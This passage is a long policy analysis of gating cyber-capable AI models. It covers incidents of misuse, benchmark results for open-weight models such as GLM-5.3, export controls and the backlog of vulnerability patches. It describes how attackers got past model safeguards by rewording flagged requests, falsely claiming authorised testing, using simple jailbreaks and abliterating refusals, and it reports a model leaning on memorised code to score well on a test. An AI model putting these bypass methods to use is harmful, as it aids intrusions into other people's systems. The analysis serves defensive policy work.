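The best-documented leaks involve public models, whose safeguards should have stopped the attackers. Between November 2025 and February 2026, an attacker broke into at least nine Mexican government organisations and stole millions of confidential records, according to a TechRadar opinion piece by a director at an IT services company, which summarises Gambit Security's investigation. The attacker used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to turn stolen server data into about 2,500 reports, then used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to act on them. Claude Code generated and ran about three quarters of the commands, and safeguards regularly slowed the attack but never stopped it.

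In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, an article on the national security site Lawfare, Uren (2026) describes a man with limited skill who hacked at least 14 companies. Investigators at OALABS Research learned his full name because he had edited his CV on the compromised server from which he launched attacks. His instructions were often vague, and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 filled in the technical steps. He claimed to be doing authorised security testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, Opus 4.5 flagged nine violations of its usage policy and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 flagged one.

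Uren concludes that nobody can tell criminal hacking from legitimate testing by reading the requests. Whether a command is lawful depends on whether the system's owner has agreed to it. This is a good reason to check identity and authorisation as well as requests, as the higher tiers do. Neither attacker had to pass such checks. Both also used models from 2025, so the cases provide little evidence of how well the newer safeguards work.

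Even a careful classifier can fail if someone finds a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards. The US government restricted Anthropic's models in June because of concern about a reported jailbreak. Anthropic later tested the same jailbreak on less capable commercial models. Aspen Digital interprets this test as an indirect challenge to the usefulness of the restrictions.

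If someone steals a login, the classifiers still work and the requests may still be logged while the thief uses it, and the developer can cancel it. The developer can't cancel a stolen copy of the model. Two incidents suggest that developers' security is imperfect, although neither is known to have exposed a model's files. The source code of Claude Code, the program around Anthropic's model, leaked publicly. fdaudens reports in *The Attack, the Defender and the Same AI Capability* that the agents that attacked Hugging Face first moved through OpenAI's research systems.

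Insiders are harder to screen out because they pass identity checks under their real names. An employee of an approved company could use the model to attack somebody else's systems, and an employee of the developer might be able to copy the model's files. Anthropic tries to limit the first risk by keeping the groups of users small. In the two higher tiers, companies that use its programming console can add only people on the team named in their application, up to a limit of 75 or 25 people depending on the tier, and every administrator counts towards that limit. A company that exceeds the limit loses access in all its workspaces until it complies again.

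Small groups help less as the number of member organisations grows. Suppose each of *n* members has an independent chance *p* of letting a login escape in a given year. The chance that at least one login escapes is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each member independently had a 1% chance of having a login stolen, an illustrative figure, the chance of at least one theft would be about 40% with Glasswing's original 50 members and 87% with 200. With thousands of members, it would be close to certain. A developer that wants to reach most defenders therefore has to expect some stolen logins and needs monitoring that can limit the damage from each one.

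### What it costs defenders

Because intent is hard to judge, commercial models' safeguards also blocked the victim of an attack. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face's security team had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, full of real attack commands and exploit code. The safeguards misclassified this work as a request for help with an attack and blocked it. The team instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could run on its own machines. fdaudens, who worked at Hugging Face until 2025, points out that this also kept the stolen credentials and attack data from leaving the company.

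Advance approval might have solved the first problem. Anthropic now lists incident response among the uses of Defense Access and aims to decide on applications within two days, but the attackers were inside Hugging Face for only about two and a half days. A company that applies during an emergency is therefore likely to get its answer too late. Even after approval, a supplier can block a request or withdraw access during an investigation. Aspen Digital therefore recommends that organisations arrange access to a capable model before they need it, and that this access not depend on another company's safety rules.

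Other defenders may not get access at all. Axios reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company may turn down applicants if it cannot confirm who they are or fears that a government could compel them to hand over access. The company is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These precautions against misuse are sensible, but they exclude some honest security firms because of where they operate or who their customers are.

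Jaya Baloo, a senior executive at Aisle, argued in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that restriction widens the gap between strong and weak defenders. Large companies can make up for a missing tool with staff and money, but small companies and public bodies can't, even though they may have the most to gain from a model that does specialised work. She compared current policy with the export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which in her view mainly delayed defenders. Aisle has a commercial interest in the question because it sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. But some researchers also told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's own figures support their complaint for the most advanced work, where Blue raised the share of requests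 completed by only half a percentage point.

The developers have tried to close the gap by subsidising access. On its *Daybreak* page, OpenAI offers $1 billion in subsidies over six months to local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. That could make access affordable, but a small utility still needs someone who can interpret the results. Aspen Digital warns that many defenders have no experience of vulnerability research and that a model produces mostly noise without people to check its findings.

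A different worry for foreign governments is that Washington could cut them off. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how this happened in June. The US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days.

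That same month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request, but warned that this shouldn't become normal practice. In July, two members of Congress proposed a law that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model capable of catastrophic harm. A shutdown would also remove protection from a hospital abroad that relied on the model to monitor its network.

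Few countries can avoid this dependence by building an equivalent model. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90% of the world's advanced AI computing power. They recommend negotiating guarantees of access, sharing resources between neighbouring countries and keeping open-weight models as a backup. They also think the danger lies mostly in the future, because basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. Losing Mythos 5 for 18 days therefore matters less to an agency that is behind on security patches.

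### Time and a record

Baloo also gave the best argument for restriction, although she doesn't accept it. Determined attackers will find another way, but controls make their work harder and reduce the number of people who can quickly exploit a new flaw. On this view, a restriction that some people get around can still be worth having, because a criminal who needs a stolen login or a fake company works more slowly than one who can open an account.

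A hosted model also gives the developer a chance to notice misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign in which a group it linked to the Chinese state had tricked Anthropic's programming tool into attacking about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work and that a few intrusions succeeded. In November Anthropic published an account from which other defenders could learn what to look for. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, Anthropic would have had no activity to detect.

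The record is useful only if someone acts on it. The man who hacked 14 companies set off ten flags in over 1,000 sessions and simply reworded his requests. Verified identities should make the record more useful, because an investigator can connect it to a real person or company, and should also deter insiders, who could lose their jobs.

The case for restricting access to buy time is strongest for well-maintained software, where an attacker needs a model as good as Mythos. It is weak for the kind of company that lost data in attacks that used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, since withholding a better model would not have protected it. Uren calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on improving security. But restricting access can provide some of the time that takes.

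The lead time that restricted access gives a defender depends on when the defender gets the model. In early June, Anthropic forecast that other companies would have comparable models in 6 to 12 months. On that forecast, the first Glasswing partners had roughly 8 to 14 months from the April announcement, the water and power companies that joined in June had 6 to 12, and a small organisation that had to wait for the October tiers had 2 to 8.

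## How the capability reaches other developers and the public

Anthropic could choose who used Mythos Preview but could not control what its competitors built. On 28 August 2026, less than three months after Anthropic's June forecast, the Chinese company Z.ai published the files of GLM-5.3, a model that did about as well as Mythos Preview on one test of exploit-writing.

### Why one developer's restraint is not enough

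Hacking skill tends to come with programming skill, as it did for Mythos Preview, and nearly every AI developer wants its models to program well. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, found that text about hacking had ended up in its general training data and that its models' practice exercises included vulnerability research tasks.

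Z.ai improved its model's hacking ability partly on purpose. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company had GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. But the model's ability to write exploits grew more than Z.ai had intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Z.ai wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability had developed "faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, so the whole improvement came from post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. A developer can therefore make a model much better at hacking without training a new base model.

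A developer can also learn from a competitor's stronger model through distillation, which means collecting that model's answers to a large number of problems and training its own model to give similar ones. This requires access to the stronger model, so Mythos Preview was hard to distil while only about 50 organisations could use it. Classifiers on a public model probably give less protection than restricted access, because they block requests for exploits but allow ordinary programming questions, and training on good answers to those may also make a model better at hacking. Z.ai has not disclosed the training data specific to GLM-5.3, so outsiders can't tell whether distillation contributed to it.

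Better surrounding software can make up for a weaker model. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University built Incalmo, a toolkit that turns a model's plan of attack into technical commands. Anthropic's *LLMs with cyber toolkits can conduct multistage cyber operations* (2025) reports that models without special cyber training could use it to carry out multistage attacks on networks with dozens of machines. The software can come from a different company than the model. Z.ai ran its model GLM-5.3 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, when it measured the model's hacking ability.

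### How far behind downloadable models are

AISI measures how far an open-weight model lags behind hosted models by finding the older hosted model it performs most like and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months in the summer of 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

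AISI tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on 70 short tasks. The easiest suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest required an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months before it. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

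The upper figure of 7 months comes from The Last Ones, the simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise fully. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled, and overall got about as far as Opus 4.5. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

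*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found the model's cyber skills comparable to those of Opus 4.6. But when hosted models are improving quickly, a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit-writing, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% and Mythos Preview, which was only two months older, at 57.2%. AISI warned that its own figures could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

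CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how a user described the work. The model refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when testers used a known jailbreak. It refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that were not framed as malicious.

Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. This overstates V4-Pro's advantage, because it didn't get nearly as far into the network. But on short tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

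In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got further than either of the models AISI had tested. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, something no model had done before Mythos Preview in April. On average it reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It did worse at writing exploits. It did not run code of its own choosing on the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cited this as a sign that the alarm about open-weight models might exceed the threat. The argument was reasonable in July, but tests of GLM-5.3 soon weakened it.

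### What GLM-5.3 can do

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the model's files for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. The files appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The table gives Z.ai's own results.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known vulnerabilities) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
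| ExploitBench (building exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (tasks solved out of 869, with six hours each) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3's first place on CyberGym is effectively a tie. Z.ai gave the model one try at each of 1,507 tasks, so the standard error of its score is

√(0.845 × 0.155 / 1507) ≈ 0.9 percentage points,

which is more than its lead of 0.7 points over Fable 5. The exploit-writing results differ much more. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench and more than tripled it on ExploitGym, but it remained well behind the best hosted models on both.

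Scores for finding flaws may overstate how well AI models would do on code they have never seen. Irregular, the company that had tested GPT-6 Astra, planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had been helped by code it had memorized in training, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. A model that has memorized the original code can compare it with the altered version and spot the change. Irregular had seen hosted models do the same, so this doesn't necessarily change how GLM-5.3 ranks against them.

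Anthropic tested exploit-writing separately. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (14%), a difference that could easily be chance. In Anthropic's own, harder test, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had solved none of them.

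GLM-5.3 achieved more when human researchers worked with it. In one session, it found several flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and chained them into an exploit that could read any file on a computer whose user visited a malicious web page. In another trial, researchers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, including one recently disclosed in Chrome, and it combined them into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40.

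GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic got past them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic also altered the files of a copy of GLM-5.3 to suppress its tendency to refuse, a technique called abliteration. Kumari reports that this weakened the refusals but left most of the model's ordinary abilities intact. So even much better refusals would not have protected GLM-5.3 for long.

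Downloading the model is easier than running it. It has 753 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model, and KIberblick puts the minimum requirement for running it at 217 GB, far beyond an ordinary laptop. But a criminal group could rent suitable servers or use a hosting company that doesn't look closely at its customers.

### Does GLM-5.3 match Mythos Preview?

GLM-5.3 is almost as good as Mythos Preview at writing exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Anthropic's count of complete exploits is the best evidence, because Anthropic tested both models itself. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. But the two organisations set up the test differently, and GLM-5.2 scored three points higher in Z.ai's version than in CAISI's. If GLM-5.3 gained as much from Z.ai's version, it would trail Mythos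 Preview by about six points in CAISI's.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had justified its own restrictions by predicting that such models would spread, so it had some interest in finding that one had arrived. But admitting that a cheaper model had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview was poor advertising. Fasano and colleagues also cite a separate CAISI assessment from 17 September, which found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

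GLM-5.3 is probably not as good at running a whole intrusion. Irregular gave it 13 long attack scenarios, and it refused none and completed three at least once. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but that hosted models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests. Because GLM-5.3 completed only three of the 13 scenarios, its average success rate can't be above 23%. Epoch AI gives 29% for Mythos Preview on Irregular's long scenarios, though these may not have been the same ones.

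Anthropic wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". That is about right for writing exploits, the skill in which Mythos Preview had stood out most, but it probably goes too far for autonomous attacks. An experienced criminal can still plan the intrusion and use GLM-5.3 for the difficult technical work, as Anthropic's researchers did, but a novice who needs the model to do everything would get much less from it.

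### The lead time

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview is dated 7 April, the day the company announced Project Glasswing. From then until Z.ai published GLM-5.3's files on 28 August, defenders had

23 + 31 + 30 + 31 + 28 = 143 days,

counting the days in each month from April to August. That is about 4.7 months. Z.ai was already selling hosted access to the model from 14 August, so the lead was only 129 days for anyone who could get past its safeguards.

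This falls within AISI's range of 4 to 7 months. AISI had not known whether open-weight models would match Mythos Preview's jump in capability. One did so in exploit-writing, without unusual delay. The lead over open-weight models may have lasted longer for whole intrusions.

In the inequality *F* + *G* < *L*, the first partners had *L* = 143 days to find a flaw, write the fix and get it installed on every important machine. Most defenders had less time. The power and water companies that joined Glasswing on 2 June had 87 days. A small organisation that waited for Anthropic's October tiers got access 39 days after attackers could download GLM-5.3, although by then it could have applied to OpenAI's Daybreak instead.

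OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. With a similar lag, open-weight models would reach its level between March and June 2027. This estimate extrapolates from only a handful of models. The lag had shortened since 2025, which suggests an earlier date. However, GLM-5.3's weak results in Irregular's long scenarios suggest a later date for complete attacks.

### Attempts to slow the spread

Z.ai delayed the public release of GLM-5.3's files by two weeks, which gave selected security partners a short time to work with the model first. It also searched real software for flaws and reported 2,436 of them in 269 projects, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026). It offered to scan open-source maintainers' code too. This could help somewhat where maintainers write fixes quickly, but two weeks is little time to get those fixes installed. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged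 it could not control how people used or altered the model after release.

A longer delay would help more, and other developers could easily copy the method, but they may lose customers to competitors during the wait. GLM-5.3's licence also requires some large companies that sell access to the model to pass a security review by Z.ai. That may encourage those companies to monitor their customers, but a criminal running a private copy can ignore the licence.

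Moonshot tried to make its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, worse at hacking before releasing it for download. It removed cyber-related material from the training text and practice exercises but kept general programming. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express. The company planned to publish the model's files by 4 November.

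The filtering doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. That reduction is real, but an attacker with many possible targets would hardly notice it. Kimi K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor, so the capability that Moonshot planned to release went up, though by less than it would have without the filtering. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures. Moonshot said it aimed not to publish a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes hosted models, the policy would allow an open-weight model as good as the best of them.

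Other people could probably train much of the missing skill back in. Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score through post-training alone, and someone with Kimi K3.1 Pro's files could try the same approach. Old vulnerabilities and their patches are public and would provide suitable exercises. But training such a large model is expensive, and Z.ai had expertise that most criminal groups lack. Filtering should therefore be harder to undo than refusals, which can be removed without teaching the model anything new. Still, if even one capable group retrains the model and publishes the result, everyone else can use it.

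Altered copies spread this way. GLM-5.3's page on Hugging Face has listed 3 fine-tuned versions, 37 compressed ones and more than 410,000 downloads in a month. Most of these copies have nothing to do with hacking, and one user may account for many downloads, but Z.ai could not get all the copies back.

**Export controls.** In the autumn China proposed rules that would ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, and restrict the export of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. The draft was open for public comment and mentions the danger to critical infrastructure, the Indian Express reports. The rules could matter a great deal because the leading open-weight models in all these tests came from China. Their effect depends on whether publishing a general-purpose model counts as exporting a tool for finding vulnerabilities. If it does, Chinese developers would have to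 keep models like GLM-5.3 off international sites or weaken them first. If the rules cover only specialised products, a company could still publish a programming model that is also very good at hacking.

Export controls also don't cover publication within a country. A model published only inside China would be available to a very large number of people, any of whom could upload it elsewhere. Developers in other countries could publish their own models. The Trump administration appeared in August to be considering ways to regulate open-weight models in the United States, according to Axios.

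**A binding restriction.** To work, a restriction would have to apply before a developer publishes a model's files, because nobody can recall them afterwards. It would have to cover every country with a developer at the relevant level, which at present means at least the United States and China. Regulators would have to test each model as an attacker would use it, with its refusals removed, good supporting software and some extra training. Otherwise a model could pass because of safeguards that its users will remove. The restriction would also have to cover modified copies, and developers would have to protect unpublished files from theft and watch for distillation, in which someone trains another model on the original's outputs.

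Governments would find it hard to agree on a limit. Hacking and programming skills overlap so much that a strict limit on hacking ability would also limit programming ability, and developers whose business depends on open-weight programming models would object. Defenders would also lose models that, as AISI points out, no provider can change or withdraw. A limit just above GLM-5.2 would have blocked GLM-5.3 but still allowed GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate the July attack. Since 28 August, such a limit could apply only to later models.

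## Fixing flaws before attackers have the tool

Defenders had 143 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's files. They found flaws quickly, but checking, reporting and repairing them took much longer. A repair also protects a machine only after it is installed there.

### From discovery to repair

When a model finds a possible flaw in somebody else's program, a person usually has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is and write a report for the program's maintainers, who are often volunteers. The maintainers write a fix, test it and release a new version, which users have to install. By convention, the finder keeps the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after the fix if the maintainers finish early, so users have time to update.

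Anthropic put more than 1,000 open-source projects through this process. By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real flaws but rated only 1,094 as high or critical, so the model had rated almost a third of the confirmed flaws too severely. In Anthropic's smaller April sample, reviewers had agreed with the model's ratings far more often.

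Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, assuming the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones. By then, Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 flaws, including some that nobody had checked, and they had fixed 75. Another 827 confirmed flaws had yet to be reported. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of people, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. They were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated bug reports from elsewhere.

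Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include flaws already fixed, and 455 of the 530 were still open, so the true average must be longer. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* called it weird that almost nothing had been patched and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures it could not check. Anthropic said the count of patches was low because most reports were still within the 90-day window, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the reports were adding to an overloaded system.

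Later figures provide a test of that explanation. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of its reports, and Coopersmith (2026) copied part of the May version to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The counts cover flaws of every severity, and the November counts include findings from other Claude models.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
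|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities flagged | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

By late August, the 90-day window had closed for every flaw reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 fixes were for those flaws, only 39% of them would have been fixed, so the window explains little of the delay. Unannounced fixes may explain some of it, and so may false alarms, because Anthropic sent many reports to maintainers without an outside check. Maintainers may also have decided that some of the minor flaws weren't worth fixing.

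The backlog is also growing. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported 3,491 more flaws and learned of 532 more fixes, or about one fix for every six or seven reports. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

Checking is also still slow. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those, but only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws had been reported to maintainers. Some of the rest were already known, and Anthropic and the firms lacked the capacity to report many others.

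Outsiders can now check some of this. For each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details. When Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that they haven't been changed. But Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic had not updated its list of hashes from May until about September. Hashes also can't show whether a flaw matters, so the published fixes are better evidence.

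### Companies that repair their own code

Repairs go faster when the organisation that finds a flaw also controls the code. In a single release, Firefox 150, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had identified, compared with 22 that Opus 4.6 had helped it find for Firefox 148. Mozilla's paid engineers put other work aside to make the fixes, and Firefox downloads its own updates.

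Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that a number of the 271 bugs are escapes from the sandbox in which Firefox runs web pages. To take over a computer with one of these, an attacker would first need a different flaw to take control inside the sandbox. When searching for escapes, Mozilla let the model alter the sandboxed part of the browser, as if an attacker had already broken into it. The fixes are still valuable, because attackers need such escapes and random testing rarely finds them.

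Other companies also repaired their own products quickly. Customers of Anthropic's scanning service used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. The partners together found more than ten thousand serious flaws in about a month, but Anthropic did not report how many they had fixed.

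The defenders-first reply therefore works best for large companies that maintain their own software, and less well for the small open-source components that they and everyone else build into their products. Anthropic's list of published flaws includes several in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. One let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. The maintainers fixed that flaw, but each manufacturer then has to put the new version into its products and get it to customers.

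### How a fix helps attackers

A security patch shows where the flaw was, and Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic measured how quickly AI models can use that information. For each of 18 security patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine, they gave each model the changed lines of code, Mozilla's severity rating, and versions of the engine from before and after the patch. The models had no internet connection and could not see Mozilla's description of the flaw or the maintainer's test for it.

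The model first had to write a file that crashed the old version but not the repaired one, to prove it had found the right flaw. Mythos Preview did this for 14 of the 18 patches, 13 of them in less than 40 minutes. The model then had to turn the crash into an exploit that could read a secret file outside the engine's reach. Mythos Preview succeeded for eight patches in about 12 hours, while the public model Opus 4.8, with its safeguards off, succeeded for two.

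Mozilla published these fixes in its source code a median of 19 days before the repaired browser came out. Mythos Preview's earliest exploit took less than an hour, which would have given an attacker 18 days to use it before users could get the update. That time is a best case, because Xiao and colleagues counted the fastest of three attempts at each step. They also tested the engine by itself, so an attacker would still have had to escape the browser's sandbox.

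Keeping source code secret didn't prevent this. Xiao and colleagues repeated the experiment with 21 patches to the Windows kernel, using only the compiled programs and Microsoft's short public notices. Mythos Preview wrote eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating company computers, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of them and forces a restart on day 11. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14, but rarely gained full control through them.

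Mythos Preview was a restricted model, so in June this was mostly a warning about the future. In October, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that an open-weight model could do much the same to a complete browser. Researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 what an unskilled attacker could have had on the day each of six Firefox versions came out. For every version, the model built a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, without the visitor doing anything more than opening the page.

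Mozilla publishes security fixes among its ordinary code changes and describes them as routine improvements, but GLM-5.3 still found them. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the researchers told the model to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable browser. It then identified the security-related changes and chose which flaws to attack, all without help. The six versions were the current ones between 17 September and 26 October, so the latest Firefox was vulnerable to this attack throughout that period.

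Each exploit cost about $1,000 in computing and took 12 to 48 hours. The whole project cost more than $100,000, partly because the researchers first had to build a realistic offline test environment and run preliminary tests. A criminal starting from nothing would also have some of these costs, but could reuse the set-up for every later version.

The published fixes alone were not enough for the attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox, which also used an unpublished flaw to get past the browser's other protections. The researchers reported the flaw and Mozilla repaired it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder. If the same flaw worked against several versions, the six successes are less independent than they look. Spending another $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome produced no working exploit, but Ament and colleagues do not think this shows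 that Chrome is safe from better prompts or stronger models.

Lambert points out that an attacker with the Firefox exploit would still have to get people to visit a malicious website, so finding the exploit is one of several steps. But criminals have long experience of luring people to websites, and finding the exploit used to be the step that required rare skill.

Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they can ship them, and release updates faster. Firefox and Chrome have both moved to weekly updates, a big improvement on 19 days, but a fix that waits even three days is public for longer than GLM-5.3 needed. Keeping fixes private would help more, but open-source projects do their work in public, and a secret fix gets less scrutiny from other programmers. Installing updates immediately is also risky, because a faulty update can cause an outage.

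### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

The US National Security Agency (NSA) secretly built EternalBlue, a hacking tool that exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. Microsoft patched the flaw on 14 March 2017, reportedly after the NSA warned it, and a month before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool.

On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, somebody released WannaCry, a program that encrypted a computer's files for ransom and used EternalBlue to copy itself to other machines. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of the hospital trusts in England. A security researcher stopped most of the spread by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran.

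NotPetya followed on 27 June, 105 days after the patch and six weeks after WannaCry had made the flaw's danger clear. The attackers, whom the American and British governments identified as Russian military hackers, hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. Inside a company, it spread with EternalBlue and a related exploit, and also used passwords collected from infected machines to log in to others. This meant one unpatched computer could bring down a network of patched ones. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs.

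The NSA guarded EternalBlue far more closely than an AI developer can guard a model it offers to customers, and still lost it. The patch made EternalBlue useless against every machine that installed it, but a leaked AI model would be harder to neutralise because its users could look for other flaws. In 2017, the patch had been public for a month when finished attack code leaked, and the known large outbreaks came after that leak. A model like GLM-5.3 might now build an exploit from a patch within days, which would leave hospitals much less time to install it than the 59 days they had in 2017.

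### How much a head start can close

The inequality *F* + *G* < *L* describes one flaw on one machine. A simple model can extend it to many flaws on many machines. It is only illustrative, and its inputs are assumptions rather than measurements. Let

- *c* be the share of flaws that defenders find,
- *u* the share of machines that never receive the fix,
- *L* the lead time in days,
- *T* the days from the start of the lead until a fix is available,
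- *h* the half-life of unpatched machines, meaning the days it takes for half of the machines that will eventually get the fix to install it.

When attackers get the tool, the average share of flaws still open is

(1 − *c*) + *c*[*u* + (1 − *u*) · 2<sup>−(*L* − *T*)/*h*</sup>].

The term 1 − *c* covers the flaws that defenders missed. The square brackets cover the flaws they found, which remain open on machines that never get the fix or haven't installed it yet. The formula assumes that fixes arrive before attackers get the tool. If *T* is greater than *L*, every flaw is still open.

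Suppose that defenders find 80% of the flaws, the lead lasts 150 days, which is close to the 143 days that Glasswing's first partners had, and fixes take 60 days. That leaves 90 days for installation. In an ordinary office, 5% of machines might never get the fix and the half-life might be 30 days. Ninety days is three half-lives, so one eighth of the remaining machines are still waiting:

0.2 + 0.8 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.125) ≈ 0.34.

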